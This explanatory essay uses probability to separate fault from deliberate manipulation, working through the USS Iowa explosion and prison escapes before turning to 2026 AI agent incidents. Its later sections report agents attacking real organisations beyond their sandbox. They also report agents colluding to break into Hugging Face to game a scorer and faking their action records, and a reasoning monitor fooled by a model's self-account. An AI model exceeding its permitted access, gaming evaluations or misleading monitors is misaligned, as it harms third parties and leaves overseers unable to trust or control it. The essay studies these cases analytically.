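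### When an examination finds no fault

Suppose that before an examination there is a 99% probability that a system failed because of a fault and a 1% probability that somebody manipulated it. Engineers then examine it in a way that finds 95% of faults, and they find nothing. If a fault caused the failure, there was a 5% chance of this result. If somebody manipulated the system and left no fault behind, the result was certain. The probability of manipulation is now:

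0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.168, or about 17%

The examination has made manipulation 17 times as probable as before, but a fault the engineers missed is still nearly five times as probable as manipulation.

| Share of faults the examination finds | Probability of manipulation after finding none |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

A second examination helps only if it can find faults the first one missed. If it works independently, would catch 95% of those faults and still finds none, the probability of manipulation rises from 17% to 80%. If the engineers use similar methods that would catch only half of them, finding none raises it to 29%. Anyone who argues by elimination therefore has to know how good the examination was. The Post Office never had grounds to rule out faults in Horizon.

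### The explosion on the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant exploded in the open breech of a gun on the battleship USS Iowa, killing 47 sailors. The loading procedure and the design of the ammunition were the safety system that should have kept the powder from igniting before the crew closed the breech.

*Battleships* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, lists seven accidental causes that the Navy's technical team first considered: friction, flame, compression, impact, static electricity, electromagnetic radiation and the characteristics of the ammunition. The team later added a deliberate act. In September 1989 the Navy announced that no defect in the gun or propellant had caused the explosion, and that the most likely culprit was the gun's captain, Clayton Hartwig, who had died in it.

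The Navy relied on other evidence as well as elimination. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* describes this evidence, which included a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as beneficiary, publications Hartwig owned about explosive devices, and an FBI psychological analysis. But Hartwig had taken out the policy more than two years before the explosion, a fact the Navy's report left out. He had also been off the duty list until the night before the explosion, when his superiors put him in charge of the gun because its crew lacked experience, so he had little time to plan.

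The physical evidence was no better. The Navy first thought that residue on the shell came from an electronic timer. When FBI analysis did not support this, the Navy switched to a chemical device made of steel wool, brake fluid and calcium hypochlorite, which contains calcium and chlorine. The GAO then asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, to check. Sandia's scientists found steel wool on the shells from all three guns in the turret, including the two that had not exploded, according to their final report in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991). The chemicals attributed to brake fluid were ingredients of a liquid that the Navy used to maintain the guns and had poured into the exploded gun to free the shell. Calcium and chlorine were present throughout the turret. The residue was therefore about as likely without a device as with one.

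Sandia also found a possible accidental cause. A mechanical rammer pushes first the shell and then the powder bags into the gun. It should push the shell at about 14 feet per second and the bags at 1 or 2, but a crew member controls both speeds with the same lever. On the Iowa the rammer had pushed the bags too far, against the base of the shell. Sandia's scientists suspected that if this happened at high speed, pellets of propellant could break and ignite the black powder in the next bag. They tested this by dropping bags of real powder, and on 24 May 1990 the powder exploded in the 18th test. The Navy stopped firing the guns and reopened its investigation, and later tests in a full-scale model of the gun caused more explosions.

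The Navy had considered compression and impact, so it may already have considered the right kind of cause. But in its earlier tests of ramming the bags too far, it had used bags of wooden pellets with powder only at the ends. None of the six earlier fatal powder explosions in US battleship turrets had been deliberate, so suppose the prior probability of sabotage was 5%. For the failure to find an accidental cause to make sabotage more probable than an accident, the tests would have had to be capable of detecting about 95% of such causes, and tests with wooden pellets could hardly detect this one.

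Sandia calculated that about one in six sets of five bags was sensitive to being rammed too fast, and that a sensitive set had about a 1 in 11 chance of exploding. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 70 chance of an explosion each time a crew rammed the bags at high speed, or as much as 1 in 16 allowing for uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times' *Cause of Blast on Battleship Iowa Eludes New Probe* reported the 1 in 16 figure as the probability that the explosion was an accident, which is the same error made in the Clark trial. Calculating that probability also requires knowing how often crews rammed the bags too fast and how often gun captains planted bombs.

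Sandia did not prove that the explosion was an accident, and the cause remains unknown. Nobody could determine how fast the rammer had moved or why it had gone too far, and the Navy's second investigation again found no accidental cause. In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, still said the evidence established no plausible accidental cause. But he also said the Navy had found no evidence of an intentional act and no clear and convincing proof against Hartwig, and he expressed regret to Hartwig's family.

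"Unknown" might also have been the right answer in 1989, but the investigating officer was under pressure to name a cause. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes him telling the Senate that regulations required him to identify, as far as possible, what he perceived to be the cause.

### Naming a suspect is not evidence

Once the Navy suspected Hartwig, it treated his belongings and friendships as clues. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines detectives investigating a murder in a city of a million people, with almost no clues. One detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass, for no particular reason. A witness then says the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that Snodgrass did it because he has brown hair and the other people they have named do not.

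Most of the work in finding a murderer is narrowing down the suspects, and a detective who starts with a name has skipped it. Getting from a million suspects to ten takes evidence that favours the right person by about 100,000 to 1. Getting from ten to an even chance of having the right person takes only another 9 to 1.

Yudkowsky adds that people often treat uncertainty about which ordinary explanation is right as support for an extraordinary one. Not knowing which of several accidents destroyed the gun did not make sabotage any more likely. The comparison with Snodgrass isn't entirely fair to the Navy, though, because Hartwig was standing at the breech, which made him an obvious suspect if somebody had set off the powder on purpose. But his being there gave the Navy no reason to think the explosion was deliberate.

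### Explanations nobody has thought of

Eliminating explanations leads to the true one only if it is on the list. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of inference to the best explanation, called this the problem of the bad lot, because the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, we also need reason to think that the truth is probably among the explanations we considered.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford has argued from history that scientists often lack that reason. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he describes how nineteenth-century biologists working on heredity repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their own theories, which he calls unconceived alternatives, even though their evidence supported those alternatives just as well.

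Defenders of inference to the best explanation reply that background knowledge makes us better than chance at thinking of true explanations. How much it helps depends on the system. A locksmith can probably list nearly every way a padlock fails, but doctors in Toronto did not think of the feeding bottles.

An investigator can allow for this by reserving some probability for unlisted explanations. Suppose in the earlier example she had split the 99% for faults into 89% for known faults and 10% for unlisted innocent causes. The examination finds 95% of the known faults but none of the unlisted causes.

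| Explanation | Before the examination | After it finds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known fault | 89% | 29% |
| Unlisted innocent cause | 10% | 65% |
| Manipulation | 1% | 6.5% |

The probability of manipulation rises to 6.5% instead of 17%. Even an examination that could detect every known fault, and found none, would raise it only to 9%, because unlisted causes would still be 10 times as likely as manipulation.

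Experience is the best guide to the size of the reserve. The investigator can look at earlier failures in which experts first found nothing, and count how often the cause turned out to be something nobody had considered. Unsolved cases will make the count uncertain. The reserve should probably be large for complex systems such as spacecraft and reactors, because their analysts have missed a lot of risk in the past.

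Someone who wants to protect a suspect can abuse the reserve by blaming an unknown fault regardless of the evidence. But an unknown fault rarely makes any particular trace likely. If the investigator finds tool marks that are 50 times as probable under manipulation as under any innocent cause, listed or not, the probability of manipulation rises from 6.5% to about 78%.

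## What changes when the thing being contained can look for a way out?

Prisoners and some AI systems look for weak points in whatever contains them, unlike the virus that escaped through a broken pipe at Pirbright or the powder that exploded on the USS Iowa. When they find one, the three explanations start to overlap. If a prisoner gets out through a loose panel in a fence, the fence had an ordinary flaw, but the prisoner also caused the failure on purpose.

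Suppose one of a fence's 1,000 panels is loose. If 100 prisoners each push one panel at random, there is about a 10% chance that somebody finds it. But a single prisoner who pushes ten new panels every night is certain to find it within 100 nights, and after that he can get out whenever he likes. The failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is accurate for random pushes, but it doesn't predict whether he will escape. Ten years without an escape would also be weak evidence that the fence is secure, unless somebody had been searching for a loose panel during those years.

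Searchers can also tell each other what they find. If 1,000 prisoners each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a gap and keep any discovery to themselves, one gets out on average. If whoever finds it tells everyone, the average rises to about 632, because there is a 63% chance that somebody finds it and all 1,000 can then leave. The chance that nobody finds anything is 37% in both cases, so you can't tell from a clean record whether the prisoners would share a discovery. If all 1,000 get out, there may still have been only one gap.

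### Three separate questions

In the burglary example, any failure that an agent caused on purpose counted as manipulation, whatever flaw the agent used. For a prison this rule is nearly useless, since it would put every escape in the same category and ignore the fence. It works better to ask three questions separately:

- Was there a flaw in the containment?
- Did the contained agent get past it on purpose?
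- What was the purpose?

Official statistics for England and Wales sort cases mainly by the second question. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* generally counts an escape when a prisoner gets free for at least 15 minutes by breaching the perimeter of a closed prison or overcoming escorting staff. Its *Releases in error* covers people whom a prison or court wrongly let go, provided the prisoner "has not deliberately played a part in the error". Typical causes are a misplaced warrant or a miscalculated sentence. An escape is therefore deliberate by definition, so the prisoner's intent can't be used to judge how good the fence was.

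Some cases fall in between. Suppose a prisoner answers to another man's name on the morning of that man's release, and the officer at the gate doesn't check. The officer's mistake is the kind that causes releases in error, but the case doesn't count as one because the prisoner deceived the officer. A governor who looked only at releases in error would miss this failure of the identity check. It is even harder to classify a prisoner who finds the gate open, half suspects a mistake and walks out, because nobody else can tell how sure he was.

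The Ministry of Justice's *Prisons data* records 14 escapes in the year to March 2026 and 78 absconds, in which prisoners typically walk away from an open prison with no secure perimeter. The prison and probation service, HMPPS (2025), recorded 12 escapes in the year to March 2025 and 9 the year before, so the increase could easily be chance. Dividing the 14 escapes by the number of prisoners would give a very low rate, but it would not be the chance that an escape attempt succeeds, because most prisoners probably never try.

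An escaped prisoner's purpose matters because it affects what he will do next. Two prisoners could escape through the same hole in the fence, one to see a dying parent and the other to silence a witness. The first may give himself up afterwards, but the second is dangerous until the police catch him.

### Claude and the open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed records of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer by themselves. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The test environments did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied them. In three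 incidents Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic found these incidents among the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. One incident took four runs, so about one run in 23,500 was part of an incident. Those four runs were hardly independent, because the fictional company in that test shared its name with a real website. Anthropic does not say that the misunderstanding affected all 141,006 runs.

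The environments should have had no connection at all. Where there was one, the containment had already failed through ordinary imperfection before Claude did anything, so the 1 in 47,000 figure does not describe a rare escape from a good container.

The low figure is the average rate at which models went on to attack a real organisation across 141,006 runs. That rate probably depended heavily on the test, and an average would hide such differences. In two of the three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and then looked elsewhere. Anthropic later built a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits, and one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

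The count also left out a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic later found in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Claude attacked on purpose, since that was the task, but it is harder to tell whether it knowingly attacked real organisations. In July Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which for most of each run treated the targets as part of the exercise, and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on that written reasoning. By then its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models were shown.

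| Model | What its reasoning said about the target | What it did | What the reruns suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Kept attacking | It attacked much less often when there were signs that it had no permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Kept attacking | Clearer signs of a real network made little difference |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until late in the run | Stopped | It usually kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck |

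Clearer signs that the network was real didn't stop Mythos 5, but unambiguous evidence did. If it had simply been mistaken, the clearer signs should have been enough. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuing the assigned task, and found no goal beyond that task. Air crash investigators can't run this kind of test, because they can't put the same pilot back in the same cockpit with one instrument changed.

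A model's account of itself can mislead other models too. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Closing accidental connections would not have prevented this, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

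Anthropic was investigating its own products, which is a reason for caution, but its second account is more critical of them than its first. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's environments.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI, another AI company, disclosed a more clearly deliberate case. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

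The containment had flaws, including a shared internal service that did not keep the agents apart. The tasks were also flawed. Their designers estimate that 30% to 40% had no permitted solution, and agents given those tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

There is also little doubt that the agents acted on purpose. Their instructions allowed only one kind of solution. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but hardly any held back for that reason.

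METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any answer reached by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

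For more direct evidence, METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' work. Classified by main motive, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If a quarter of the larger group belonged in the smaller one, the two groups would be about equal.

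The agents' reasoning may still be better evidence than Claude's was. They worked hard to fake the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

METR had limited access. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic reran Claude with different evidence, but METR could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

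The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the attackers they were studying, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The conclusion that the attack was deliberate doesn't depend much on the agents' analysis, since days of coordinated action also support it, but the conclusion about the main motive depends on that analysis much more.

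The agents' failures depended on one another. METR estimates that participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90% after one agent found a serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Most of the 700 attackers were using what a few others had discovered, so an investigator should not count them as 700 separate failures of containment.

### Error, obedience or purpose?

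Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers are too quick to read intentions into what AI systems do. They criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not want it to have, and compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

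They think scheming research has repeated some of these mistakes. One is to use perfect behaviour as the null hypothesis, although random variation will make any model misbehave occasionally, even if it has no bad aim. Another is to leave out obedience as an explanation. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but we would also expect this result if models usually follow instructions.

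Conflicting instructions cause similar trouble. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down will sometimes fail to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, and nobody would be alarmed. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future, and they accept some of the evidence. For example, they agree that a model often cheated in one study, where it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games. But they object to the study's broader definition of cheating, which could include a merely bad move.

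Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of these criticisms and respond by looking for cases outside the laboratory. They collected posts on the social network X from October 2025 to March 2026 that included screenshots or shared conversations with AI systems. A language model scored 183,420 reports, and 698 separate incidents passed the threshold for behaviour related to scheming. These incidents came from ordinary use, which is a good answer to the complaint that researchers write scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The complaint about anecdotes still stands, because people post the dramatic cases and nobody knows in how many conversations nothing happened.

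In the 2026 break-ins, obedience explains much of what Claude did, since its task was to attack something. Obedience explains the attack on Hugging Face less well, because the instructions ruled out that kind of solution. But the agents there also received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents. Anthropic's reruns come closest to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for, because they compare the same situation with and without a particular piece of evidence.

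Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the scoring model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. An incident counted only if an explanation related to scheming was more plausible than an innocent one, and 516 of the 698 incidents got the lowest score that counted. Even so, several of the most harmful incidents involved agents that deleted databases or other important data, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence may explain these better than any hidden aim.

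They expect this default to become less reliable as models improve, because more capable models are less likely to misunderstand their instructions. In an invented example, a weak model misunderstands 1 instruction in 100 and knowingly ignores 1 in 1,000. If it does something its user told it not to do, the odds are 10 to 1 that it misunderstood. A better model misunderstands only 1 in 10,000 but still knowingly ignores 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 10 to 1 that it knowingly ignored the instruction. For the same reason, the share of airliner crashes that are deliberate rises as accidents become rarer.

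This assumes that better models ignore instructions as often as weaker ones, which may not be true. In the simulated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If misunderstanding and disobedience became rarer at the same rate, the odds would stay at 10 to 1 in favour of a misunderstanding, and the default would be as good as before.
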